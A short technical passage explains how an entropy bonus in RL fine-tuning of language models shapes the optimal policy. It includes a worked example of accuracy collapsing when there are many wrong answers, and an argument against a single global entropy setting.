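The simplest remedy is to add a multiple $\alpha$ of the policy's entropy to the objective. This is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a reference model that assigns every output the same probability, so the optimum is proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that small differences in score therefore become large differences in probability here too.

An entropy bonus also rewards variety among wrong answers. Suppose a problem has one right answer and 1,000 wrong ones. If the bonus has weight $\alpha = 0.1$, the optimal policy is right 96 per cent of the time, but at $\alpha = 0.2$ this falls to 13 per cent. With only ten wrong answers, the policy would still be right 94 per cent of the time at $\alpha = 0.2$. Using one setting for all prompts can therefore reduce accuracy slightly on some and severely on others. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning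 Boundary* (2026) argues against global entropy control on the related grounds that easy prompts benefit from a sharper distribution, while prompts at the edge of the model's ability need their entropy preserved.
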